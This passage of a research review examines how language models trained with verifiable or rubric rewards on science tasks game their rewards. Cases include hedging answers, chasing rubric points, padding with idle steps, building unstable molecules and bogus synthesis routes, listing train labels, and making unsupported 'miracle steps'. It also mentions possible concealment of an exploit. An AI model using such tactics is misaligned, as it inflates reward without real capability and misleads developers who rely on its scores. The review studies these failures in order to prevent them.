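| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.475 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.50 |

With a partial credit of 0.5, the shortcut earns more reward on average than an honest attempt early in training, until p passes 0.275. But p rises only if the policy keeps making honest attempts. If early updates have already moved most of its probability to the shortcut, the policy may stall in the way Shang and colleagues analysed, and p may never reach 0.275.

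The success rate also varies between questions. A policy with an average p of 0.30 might succeed 55 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 5 per cent on the other half. It would get the most reward by answering the easy half honestly and using the shortcut on the hard half, where the developer probably most wanted it to improve.

GRPO favours the shortcut more than the table suggests. If p is 0.05, about 81 per cent of groups with four shortcut answers and four honest ones contain no fully correct answer. In those groups, the shortcut answers usually score above the mean, however small c is. Lowering c therefore helps only in groups that contain a correct answer, which are rare early in training.

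The next table lists five shortcuts of this kind. The evidence for them in scientific training is uneven.

| Shortcut | Scientific example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting only the easy constraint | A molecule with the right formula but no ester | Observed in instruction following; in science, judges have credited half-met criteria |
| Copying the input or a common scaffold | Returning a molecule unchanged when the task is to improve it | Inferred from reward formulas and from developers' precautions |
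| Hedging | Naming two binding sites, or a solubility between two plausible values | Inferred; in chemistry, training has made sampled predictions bunch together |
| Collecting rubric points | A long explanation that covers many side issues and gets the main point wrong | Observed in science and medicine |
| Adding useless steps | A physics solution padded with correct but irrelevant equations | Observed in household tasks; inferred for science |

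### Easy constraints and near copies

In an experiment by Shang and colleagues, a model learned to start with a verb but ignored the rule about the alphabet. This is the clearest case of a policy meeting only the easy constraint. A policy that earns half a point for the formula, as one of ether0's specialists did, could do the same, but for chemistry this remains only a plausible risk.

Similarity rewards give a near miss even more credit. In *MolLangData* (2026), a model writes a molecule's SMILES from a description. Any valid molecule earns 0.1 plus its Tanimoto similarity to the target, and an exact match earns another 0.4. Before a penalty for long responses, the right molecule earns 1.5 and a wrong one with a similarity of 0.8 earns 0.9, or 60 per cent as much. If a common scaffold, such as a steroid's four fused rings, accounts for most of the target's substructures, the policy could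 collect much of this reward by writing the scaffold and guessing the attached groups. But the similarity term also gives closer guesses more reward, so whether it helps or harms depends on how often the policy can turn a near miss into a match.

Copying is a particular risk in molecular optimisation, where the prompt contains a molecule and the task is to improve one of its properties while keeping most of its structure. *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (2026) uses a reward that is a weighted sum of a property score and the similarity to a reference molecule. If the prompt shows that reference, a policy can get full credit for similarity by repeating it. With equal weights, it would receive half the maximum reward, plus any credit for the unchanged molecule's property score.

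Some developers have anticipated this. *MolMem* (2026) gives −0.3 for returning the current molecule unchanged and doesn't reward similarity. It penalizes molecules that differ too much from the original and rewards the rest in proportion to the improvement in the property, so a trivial edit earns very little. *Logos* gives no credit on one reward term if the answer matches an example molecule from the prompt, but that term has a weight of only 0.1, and a copied example that resembles the target still earns credit on the similarity terms. Neither precaution proves that a policy had been copying.

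Near copies can also come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Before reinforcement learning, *MolMem* fine-tunes its model on pairs of molecules with a similarity of at least 0.6. The resulting model stays close to its input and scores well on similarity even when the property hardly improves. Because the model learns this before any reward is applied, a developer needs to compare the policy with its SFT starting point before attributing near copies to the reward.

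Removing similarity from the reward can cause the opposite problem. *PGFS++* (2026) describes an earlier system, PGFS+, that modifies molecules through a series of reactions. When its reward depended only on a property such as QED, a standard score of drug-likeness, PGFS+ turned hundreds of different input molecules into the same high-scoring output. This is an observed case of gaming in chemistry, but the system gamed a property score rather than partial credit. *PGFS++* adds a bonus for similarity to the input and caps the reward when similarity is too low. The bonus discourages producing the same output for many inputs but brings back some incentive to copy the input, so its weight has to balance these effects.

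### Hedging

A policy that is unsure between two answers can sometimes earn a higher average reward by giving both. Suppose a question asks which amino acid in an enzyme binds a particular metal ion, the reference answer is a single amino acid, and the verifier uses the overlap score for sets. Naming only the right amino acid earns 1, and naming it along with a wrong one earns 2/3. If the first candidate is right with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, naming only the first earns 0.50 on average and naming both earns 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53. In general, adding the second candidate raises the average reward if it is more than half as likely to be right as the first.

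The overlap score limits how much a model can gain by listing extra candidates. Listing all 300 amino acids of a protein would earn less than 0.01, whereas a reward that counts only how many of the reference items appear in the answer would give that list full marks. Even with the overlap score, a policy choosing among four equally likely candidates earns 0.40 by listing them all, compared with an average of 0.25 for guessing one. The policy can therefore score better without working out which amino acid is correct, even though the question asked for only one. A chemist might still welcome a list that reflects real uncertainty.

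For numerical questions, this shortcut means answering with a value in the middle. Suppose that, based on what a policy has learned, a molecule's solubility (log S) is equally likely to be −2 or −6. The policy can answer with one of these values or with −4. The table gives the average reward for each choice, where d is the answer's distance from the true value.

| Reward | Answering −4 | Choosing −2 or −6 |
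|---|---|---|
| 1 if d is at most 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 − d/3, or 0 if d exceeds 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 − d/8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −d² | −4 | −8 |

When a model is unsure which of two numerical values is correct, it can answer with the value midway between them. This answer is certain to be wrong, but a reward based on squared error strongly favours it. A narrow error scale favours choosing one of the two values, because being close to both earns less than being right about one. A scale wide enough to cover every plausible error gives both strategies the same expected reward.

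Models could game partial credit for molecular formulas in a similar way. *Evaluating the Progression of Large Language Model Capabilities for Small-Molecule Drug Design* (2026) includes a task in which the model writes a molecule's formula given its SMILES string and gets partial credit for atom counts close to the correct ones. A policy could earn some credit without counting atoms by writing a formula typical of drug molecules, with the number of carbons estimated from the length of the string.

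*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) provides the nearest experimental evidence from chemistry. Park, Chae and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the solubility, hydration energy and lipophilicity of molecules (roughly, how much more readily they dissolve in fat than in water), as well as the speed and memory use of computer programs. One version of the reward was the negative squared error of each sampled prediction. They then used the spread of repeated predictions to build intervals that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time.

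After SFT, the intervals' coverage differed from the 90 per cent target by an average of 15 percentage points across the five datasets. After training on squared error, the average gap was 42 points. Coverage can exceed 90 per cent by at most 10 points, so many of these intervals must have been far too narrow. The policy had learned to give nearly the same number each time, whether or not it had good reason to be confident. A reward that also gave credit for an appropriate spread reduced the gap to 3 points.

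The predictions didn't get worse, so this isn't gaming in the sense of lost correctness. The typical error went from 0.881 to 0.878 units for solubility and from 0.820 to 0.822 for lipophilicity, and it fell by about 7 per cent for hydration energy. Park and colleagues averaged 32 samples for each prediction and didn't test whether the policy chose middling values when two distinct answers were plausible. Their results do show that squared error removes a signal of uncertainty that could help a chemist decide which predictions to check in the laboratory.

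### Rubric points without an answer

Rubrics spread the reward over many criteria, and a policy can often meet the minor ones without solving the problem. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, encountered this problem while building Dr. SCI, a dataset of about a million science questions. A little over half are open-ended, and a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each of those. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and common mistakes, called pitfalls, 0.9.

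One question asks which ancestral traits distinguish archosaurs, the group that includes crocodiles and birds, from other reptiles. Its rubric has four essential criteria, four important ones, two optional ones and four pitfalls, with a total weight of 11. The essential criteria include describing the four-chambered heart and the air-filled bones, and under the rubric's definition, an answer that omits an essential point is invalid. Yet if avoiding a pitfall earns its weight, a response that meets everything except the essential criteria scores 7/11, or 0.64.

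Chen and colleagues compared rewards on 100,000 open-ended questions, starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model each time. Training on a plain weighted average of the criteria, as in the earlier Rubrics as Rewards method, led to what they call point-chasing, where the model wrote longer and longer responses to pick up points across many criteria instead of taking the steps that would solve the problem. After 100 steps, its responses averaged more than 8,192 tokens, compared with about 6,300 for a model trained on questions with verifiable answers. Open-ended questions may need longer answers, which could explain part of the difference.

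The longer responses brought little benefit. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, rose from 47.5 to 48.7 per cent, a gain of between two and three of its 198 questions. When Chen and colleagues added a check of the final answer, with a weight of 4.0, accuracy reached 50.8 per cent. On an open-ended version of the test, the model trained with the plain rubric scored 18.7 per cent and the model trained with the added answer check scored 23.6. The starting score is unclear, because one table gives 16.3 per cent and another gives 24.6 for what appears to be the same model. If the higher figure is right, both rewards made the model worse on open-ended questions.

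Chen and colleagues partly blame the small spread of the rubric rewards, which they argue gives GRPO a weak signal. The rewards had a standard deviation of 0.097 over 1,000 responses, compared with 0.238 with the answer check. But GRPO normalizes away the size of these differences. A small spread therefore mainly makes the advantages noisier, because one mistaken verdict on a minor criterion can decide whether a response scores above the mean.

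The answer check makes the shortcut less rewarding but doesn't remove it. In the archosaur example, the check raises the total weight to 15, so the response without any essential point earns 0.47 instead of 0.64. But a response that meets all the other criteria and gives a wrong final answer would still earn 11/15, or 0.73. Chen and colleagues mention an optional rule that generally keeps the reward below 0.5 unless the final answer is right.

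Accuracy fell to 42.7 per cent with a judge that gave each answer a single pass-or-fail verdict. In an early run with such a judge, the model learned to submit a meaningless placeholder as its final answer because the judge accepted it. Switching from partial credit to a binary reward therefore does not protect against gaming if the judge is poor.

#### Grading the judge with a panel

Chen and colleagues inferred that models were chasing points mostly from response lengths, test scores and examples. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the undeserved credit directly. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,806 science prompts and, in separate runs, on 12,519 medical prompts. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that a judge marked as met.

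Some training runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses on the same criteria but had no influence on training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 76 per cent of the science criteria and the stronger one on 92 per cent. Most of the weak judge's mistakes were too lenient. In science, 19.8 per cent of its verdicts credited a criterion that the panel graded as unmet, and 4.4 per cent denied credit for one that the panel graded as met. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, finds the same leniency in rubric judges generally.

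Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit. They then calculated the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Training judge | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63 to 75 per cent |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19 to 28 per cent, with no upward trend |
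| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39 to 65 per cent |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21 per cent, with no upward trend |

By the end of the science run with the weak judge, three-quarters of the new credit was wrong. This figure leaves out criteria that the judge had already credited at the previous check, so it isn't the share of total reward that was wrong. Inconsistent judging could also explain the figure. A weak judge may grade the same borderline criterion differently from one check to the next, which creates some wrong new credit even if the policy isn't changing. Once the policy runs out of real improvements, these random reversals make up a growing share of the new credit.

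The reward curves are stronger evidence of gaming. With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply in both subjects, while the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose much less and peaked partway through training. On HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a decline that did not show in the training reward. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving until training ended. Each setting had only one run, but 14- and 32-billion-parameter models trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge showed the same pattern.

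Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by cause. In 36 per cent, a criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. For example, a science rubric might require a response to name a catalyst and explain how it lowers the activation energy, and the judge would give full credit for the name alone, which is the easier part. In another 35 per cent, the judge gave credit for something the response only implied or left unsupported. In the rest, the judge matched too loosely, for example by accepting a related concept or a mention of the general topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but the proportions from each cause were nearly the same.

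#### When the rubric itself is the problem

Even after medical training with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the original model's responses on 78.4 per cent of prompts when judging without the rubric. With the rubric, it preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses were 1.07 points more complete than the original's, but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.91 points less concise.

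The damage was smaller in science. With the stronger judge, overall quality fell by 0.31 points, and the panel preferred the trained model on 37.6 per cent of prompts when it graded without the rubric. With the weak judge, quality fell by 1.65 points. Both science runs raised the reward, but the panel rated the answers as worse.

The rubrics probably encouraged this. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90 per cent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9 per cent was for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The responses grew longer and contained more false claims. It is easy to list the facts a good answer should mention, but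 impossible to list every false statement it should avoid.

These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with a different balance of criteria to test the explanation. Their panel also consists of language models, which might miss the same errors as the judges. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which training against a judge that reasons before answering produced creative writing that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate it. If something similar happened here, the true amount of wrong credit is higher than the panel found.

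### Earning credit for behaviour

Developers of agents, which are models that take a series of actions, often reward good working habits as well as right answers. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a run in which this went wrong. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter model that answered general-knowledge questions by searching for information. Its reward was

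r = F₁ + w_g · G − w_c · C − w_r · R − w_a · A

F₁ measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference. G measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer. C penalizes the number of searches, R penalizes repeated searches, and A penalizes malformed commands. Each w is a weight. All the terms apply whether or not the answer is right.

Around step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on 26.8 per cent of held-out questions, and the training reward was rising. By step 1,000, the reward had reached about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9 per cent. The passages supported about 88 per cent of the answers, and the agent was making about one search per question. Later in the run, its responses grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the collapse returned.

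According to Verma, the agent learned to search a lot and produce answers that looked well supported. But the figure of one search per question suggests a simpler strategy. An agent that searches once and copies a phrase from the results gets a high score for support and avoids the penalties for extra and repeated searches, though it will often be wrong on questions that require combining two facts. Either way, the agent could raise its reward without finding the right answer.

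The size of the fall is uncertain because this was a single run. Verma also warns that some of the project's early tests had only about 36 questions per dataset and ranked models differently from later tests with 500. The behaviour terms had some use, since when Verma rewarded only F₁, the agent made many pointless searches and training collapsed by about step 600. An agent that searches the scientific literature would face the same incentives, because a quotation from a real paper can support an answer to a different question.

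#### Steps that do nothing

Crediting each step gives a policy more opportunities to game the reward, because it can repeat a step that earns credit. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. The policy was a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and episodes lasted up to 50 steps.

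Fan and colleagues used a simple rule to score each step: 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. They subtracted the mean score of all steps in the group, divided by the standard deviation, and added the result to GRPO's usual advantage. If 60 per cent of steps score 1, each of those gains 0.82 and each of the others loses 1.22. In the first round of training, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups, so these scores provided almost all of the signal in those groups.

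The rule removed useless actions such as trying to open something that isn't there. But looking around, checking the inventory and examining an object all produce new text, so they satisfied the rule without advancing the task. The policy took these actions more and more often. Its success rate was above plain GRPO's after 10 rounds and then fell below it. The table gives success rates after 60 rounds, except for the untrained model.

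| Training | Success in familiar rooms | Success in new rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 per cent | 4.8 per cent |
| GRPO | 37.1 per cent | 26.4 per cent |
| GRPO with rule-based step credit | 11.4 per cent | 5.2 per cent |
| GRPO with step credit from a decision model | 72.1 per cent | 82.9 per cent |

The decision model in the last row is a separate model that estimates the probability that each step made progress. It gave idle actions low scores, and their share fell from 23 to 3 per cent. Each trained row comes from a single run, but the gaps are large. Credit for steps can evidently help a lot if it tracks progress, but a rule that sounds reasonable can cancel nearly everything the model would have learned from GRPO without it.

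Accurate scores for individual steps can still train the wrong behaviour. Fan and colleagues also trained an agent to shop on a simulated website. At first it usually bought the wrong product, so the decision model correctly scored most purchases low and searches higher. When the method compared all steps with one another, the agent learned to browse more and buy less, although it could only succeed by buying something. Comparing purchases only with other purchases solved the problem.

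Adding step credit can lower accuracy even when the model isn't gaming it. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) varies the weight on step credit and finds that a high weight can harm training even while the credit still agrees with a reference measure of each step's value. In one high-weight run, accuracy fell from a peak of 27 per cent to 15.5 per cent. The policy hadn't found a flaw in the credit, or at least not one that the reference could detect. A developer who sees such a decline should check what the policy is doing before concluding that it has found a loophole.

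In science, the risk of gaming depends on how closely partial credit is tied to the goal. A physics verifier that rewards every equation with consistent units would reward correct equations that have nothing to do with the problem. If a synthesis planner earned credit for each ingredient it found in a supplier's catalogue, it could raise its score by adding ethanol and table salt to every route.

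## How models game pass-or-fail verifiers

A binary reward removes the incentive to settle for a partly correct answer. If the reward for the ester question is 1 for an ester with the right formula and 0 for anything else, butanoic acid earns nothing. But the policy can still game the reward if the verifier accepts answers that its developers didn't want. A shortcut earns more on average than honest attempts whenever it is more likely to pass. If honest attempts at a hard question succeed 5% of the time, a shortcut that passes 10% of the time is the better strategy. The developers have no partial credit to lower, so their only remedy is to change what the verifier accepts.

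### Unwanted molecules that pass

ether0's formula task shows how much room a strict check can leave. One question gives the formula C₂₇H₃₇N₃O₄, which belongs to a real molecule, but any plausible molecule with those atoms passes. Early versions of the verifier checked little more than atoms, bonds and electrons. That made peroxides an easy way to reach the oxygen count, because two oxygen atoms fit between any two bonded atoms without changing the number of hydrogens.

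In the solubility task, policies added hydrazine groups, which contain two nitrogen atoms joined by a single bond. These groups attract water, so adding them is a quick way to raise the predicted solubility, but many hydrazines are toxic or unstable. Andrew White, one of ether0's developers, described another case in the January 2026 Latent Space podcast episode *Automating Science*. Policies lined up all the required nitrogens in a chain, sometimes six in a row. White had been telling colleagues that such compounds were impossible when one sent him a *Nature* report that chemists had just made a six-nitrogen compound. It was extremely unstable, and White still regards the policies' versions as reward gaming.

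Hand-written rules, trained models and the drug-likeness score QED all failed to stop these exploits. QED combines several properties, such as a molecule's weight and its number of polar groups, into one number, so good values for most of them can probably outweigh one bad chemical group.

Narayanan and colleagues had more success with their plausibility check, which compares a molecule's rings and atom surroundings with a collection taken from known molecules. To exclude hypothetical compounds, they used evidence that someone had made each molecule, such as a laboratory test in the ChEMBL database or a hazard classification in PubChem. In a chain of six nitrogens, the third atom has only nitrogens within two bonds on either side, so even without a rule about nitrogen, the chain fails unless some known molecule contains five in a row. They call the check essential and also apply it when they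 test the finished model.

Nitro groups passed the check because they are common in real chemicals. Each contains one nitrogen and two oxygens, so two of them would account for all four oxygens in C₂₇H₃₇N₃O₄ and two of its three nitrogens. Policies used nitro groups far too often for models meant to design drug-like molecules. An answer that does this meets every stated requirement but violates a preference that the verifier didn't include.

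Narayanan and colleagues listed six unwanted features: nitro groups, peroxides, hydrazines, charged amines, multiple thiol bonds, and saturated chains of seven or more carbons. When they merged the specialists, they removed answers with any of these features from four tasks. They couldn't do the same for SMILES completion, because too few answers would have remained. That might mean the policy had come to rely on these features, but some of the fragments it had to complete may already have contained them.

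In the last 50 of the final run's 434 steps, they also gave a bonus of 1 to correct answers without any of the six features. The policy couldn't get the bonus by writing an incorrect molecule that avoided the features. They wanted to discourage the features without marking correct answers wrong, but GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Suppose that two of four answers are correct and have none of the features, one is correct but has a nitro group, and one is wrong. Without the bonus, each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.58. With it, the rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 0, and the nitro compound's advantage is −0.30, so the update makes a correct answer less likely. That seems acceptable late in training, when the policy can usually find an alternative without the features, but it could have slowed learning at the start.

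### Exploits in planning syntheses

The team had to repair the retrosynthesis verifier several times before it required every ingredient to be purchasable. White described these repairs in the podcast and had earlier written an essay on the team's efforts to prevent reward gaming in chemistry (White, 2025). The blog post *links for july* reproduces one of the questions, which asks for a commercially feasible one-step route to Cc1cccc(CN(C)CC(C)O)c1O. The examples below apply the exploits White described to this molecule.

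At first the ingredients didn't have to be purchasable, so the policy would remove one atom from the target, list the result as an ingredient, and propose putting the atom back. Here it could leave out the methyl group on the nitrogen and suggest buying Cc1cccc(CNCC(C)O)c1O, which is about as hard to obtain as the target.

The team then required at least one ingredient to be purchasable, but not all of them, because chemists sometimes order custom-made compounds. In response, the policy added nitrogen gas, which is easy to buy and plays no part in the reaction. When the team required the purchasable ingredient to take part, the policy switched to acid–base chemistry. It could list the target without the hydrogen on its phenol group, plus an ordinary acid to supply that hydrogen. The acid is purchasable and reacts, but the other ingredient is still essentially the target.

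After these exploits, the team required every ingredient to be purchasable and built the large catalogue that the verifier searches. Each earlier version gave a clear yes or no but used the wrong test for whether a synthesis was useful. White's account is from memory and gives no frequencies, so it shows how the exploits worked but not how quickly they spread.

According to Latent Space's transcript, another shortcut came from the training data, in which the team had accidentally sorted the reagents alphabetically. The policy relied on this order and did badly on the test data, which wasn't sorted that way. The team at first suspected the algorithm or its settings. A stricter verifier wouldn't have helped, because the answers it accepted during training were correct.

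### Listing examples instead of finding a rule

Logic puzzles give a more exact measure of how often models game a binary verifier. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark that gives a model facts about some trains, such as the colours of their cars, and tells it which go east and which go west. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Scientists do something similar when they look for the feature that makes some compounds toxic and others harmless.

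The usual verifier runs the rule on the given trains and accepts it if every label is correct. It doesn't check that the rule is general, so a model can pass by listing each train's label (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east and so on), which couldn't classify a new train.

To detect this, Helff and colleagues ran each answer a second time on the same puzzle with new names for the trains and cars. Renaming breaks an answer that lists names but doesn't affect a rule about red cars. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second. This method needs only the model's output, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden. It would miss a shortcut that identifies each train by a full description of its cars, since renaming doesn't change the description.

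The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty, with 250 in each. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Hardest tier solved with a general rule | Shortcuts in hardest tier | Shortcuts in all tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 per cent | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44 per cent | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23 per cent | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8 per cent | 0 | 0 |
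| GPT-5 nano | 3 per cent | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1, 32 billion parameters | 2 per cent | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3, 32 billion parameters | 2 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 per cent | 0 | 0 |

The usual verifier alone would pass GPT-5 nano on about 77 per cent of the hardest tasks and GPT-5 on only about 50 per cent, but GPT-5 ranks higher when the names are changed.

Some shortcuts looked like real rules. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has any of several named cars, which is the same list in a different form. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged the model to conceal the exploit. A simpler explanation is that the task asks for a rule, so the model wrote its list as one.

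They also conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models produced none. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI hasn't published its training methods, so its models are only presumed to have been trained without RLVR. The two groups also differ in ability and in how long they reason. Two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR produced no shortcuts. The comparison between OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1 is stronger evidence, because the later model had a similar setup with more RLVR, and the number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 13.

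The best evidence that the reward can cause the behaviour comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier and the other with the renamed puzzles. In the first run, the scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum reward of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had only one run of each kind, on one type of puzzle, so it doesn't show how common this is elsewhere. It does show that a model can learn such a shortcut halfway through training, after a long period in which the reward seemed to be working.

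### Right answers from unsound reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts a right answer even when the reasoning behind it is bad. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on final answers. Four annotators helped sort the model's unsound solutions into six kinds.

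| Kind of flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring the result true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing x = 1003 after some confused steps, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
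| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

These flaws aren't equally serious. Forgetting to check that x isn't 0 leaves a gap in an otherwise useful solution, but a miracle step suggests that the reasoning didn't produce the answer.

To test where the answers reached by miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers to each problem. These included the right answer for 83 per cent of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 per cent of those with other flaws. Across all the problems in each of the four test sets, the figure ranged from 33 to 73 per cent. For a competition whose answers are integers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right answer 6.4 per cent of the time.

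They consider memorisation from pre-training a likely contributor. This is plausible, but the miracle-step group is small, and a model can also use clues in the question to narrow down the answer. Whatever the cause, rewarding these unsupported jumps trains the model to repeat them, and they will fail on new problems.

The flaw can make a model look much more capable than it is. Given 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model reached a right answer at least once on about 58 per cent of the problems, but reached one with sound reasoning on only 26.7 per cent. A reward that graded the whole solution against a rubric for each problem raised the share solved with sound reasoning to 62.6 per cent and cut miracle steps by 71 per cent. The Dr. SCI experiments showed that rubrics have weaknesses too, but here the rubrics were used on problems with definite answers.

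Stronger models had the same weakness to a lesser degree. On 32 problems that the small model had solved only with unsound reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers had unsound reasoning, as did 12 of the 25 from o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Mang and colleagues chose these problems because models tend to take shortcuts on them, so unsound reasoning should be less common on ordinary problems.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in science. They looked for solutions in which a model guesses, searches for or recalls an answer at the step where the problem calls for a derivation. In 66 per cent of the physics shortcuts, the model guessed a formula and fitted it to the problem. In 60 per cent of the chemistry shortcuts, it proposed an answer, often from memory, and checked only that the answer was consistent with the question. For example,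 a model might recall a compound that fits a spectrum without ruling out others that fit equally well.

Ren and colleagues report that shortcuts accounted for between 8.2 and 44.1 per cent of right answers across the models they tested. They call these figures lower bounds because their automatic judge found only 61 per cent of the shortcuts that experts had identified. But the judge's reported rates also imply that about a third of the solutions it flagged were ones the experts considered sound, and slightly more than half in chemistry. The shortcut figures are therefore better read as rough estimates than as lower bounds.

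Some of the cases are also debatable. One problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until one set matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory, but the multiplication proves the answer is right, and many scientists would solve the problem the same way. Whether to reward it depends on whether the developer wants correct answers or practice in a particular kind of reasoning.

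### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

Guessing is a much bigger problem when the question supplies the options. Suppose a policy can solve some share of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. The table shows what share of its accepted answers are lucky guesses.

| Possible answers | Policy can solve 20 per cent | Policy can solve 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 options | 50 per cent | 83 per cent |
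| 10 options | 29 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 1,000 equally likely numbers | 0.4 per cent | 2 per cent |

On hard questions with four options, most of the reasoning that earns reward may therefore have nothing to do with the answer.

Random guessing alone isn't gaming, because its success rate doesn't rise. The reward rises once the policy learns to predict the label from a cue that doesn't require understanding the question, such as a tendency for the right option to be longer than the others. The policy can also memorise answers. If it guesses at random among four options, 68 per cent of groups of four answers contain both right and wrong ones, and training on each of those groups makes the labelled option more likely the next time the question appears. Over its whole run, ether0's multiple-choice specialist would have seen each question about 39 times on average.

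Narayanan and colleagues suspect that memorisation partly explains why ether0's lead over other models was smaller on multiple-choice questions than on tasks where it writes its own molecule. Many of the molecule-writing tasks have more than one right answer, so the policy can keep exploring instead of memorising one. But the multiple-choice tasks had far less data, which could also explain the smaller lead.

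### When a verifiable reward is safe

Only some verifiers prevent gaming, though developers sometimes claim that verifiable rewards prevent it in general. Many developers prefer verifiable rewards because they expect them to be harder to game, which is reasonable when comparing fixed rules with learned reward models. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* quotes the explanation given for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training.

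The claim holds best when the verifier requires an exact match with a unique answer that is hard to guess. In reaction prediction, a policy chooses from an enormous number of possible molecules, so it is very unlikely to match the recorded product without knowing it or working it out. Peroxides and nitro groups don't help unless the real product contains them. Even here, the verifier checks only the answer, which the model may have derived, memorized, or inferred from the order of the reagents. Ren and colleagues also found that shortcuts were especially common on problems with short, easily checked answers, the kind developers like to use for RLVR.

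A model can game a pass-or-fail verifier that tests only part of what the developer wants. It can propose an unstable molecule that matches the required formula, or label ten trains correctly without finding a general rule. For programming tasks, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) discusses verifiers that run only the tests a model can see, or that accept printed output as proof that a program works. A program can pass the first kind by storing the expected results and the second by printing them.

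It is less clear how quickly models find such flaws. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that gaming has become worse and more sophisticated as developers have scaled up RLVR. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which tested coding models on verifiers with 26 kinds of deliberate flaw, found that Qwen models learned to exploit them very slowly unless the prompt asked them to. The ether0 policies exploited flaws without being asked, perhaps because a model trying to reach an atom count can easily produce a peroxide by mistake, whereas it would rarely tamper with a test by chance. A flaw is most dangerous when the model already exploits it occasionally by accident before training.

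Developers of large models no longer treat a pass as sufficient. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a second model examined code that had passed its tests, and any submission it classified as a successful hack received no reward. For science, the safest alternative would be to train only on questions with a single recorded answer, but that would exclude most molecular design, where useful answers are often unrecorded.

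## Detecting gaming and repairing the reward

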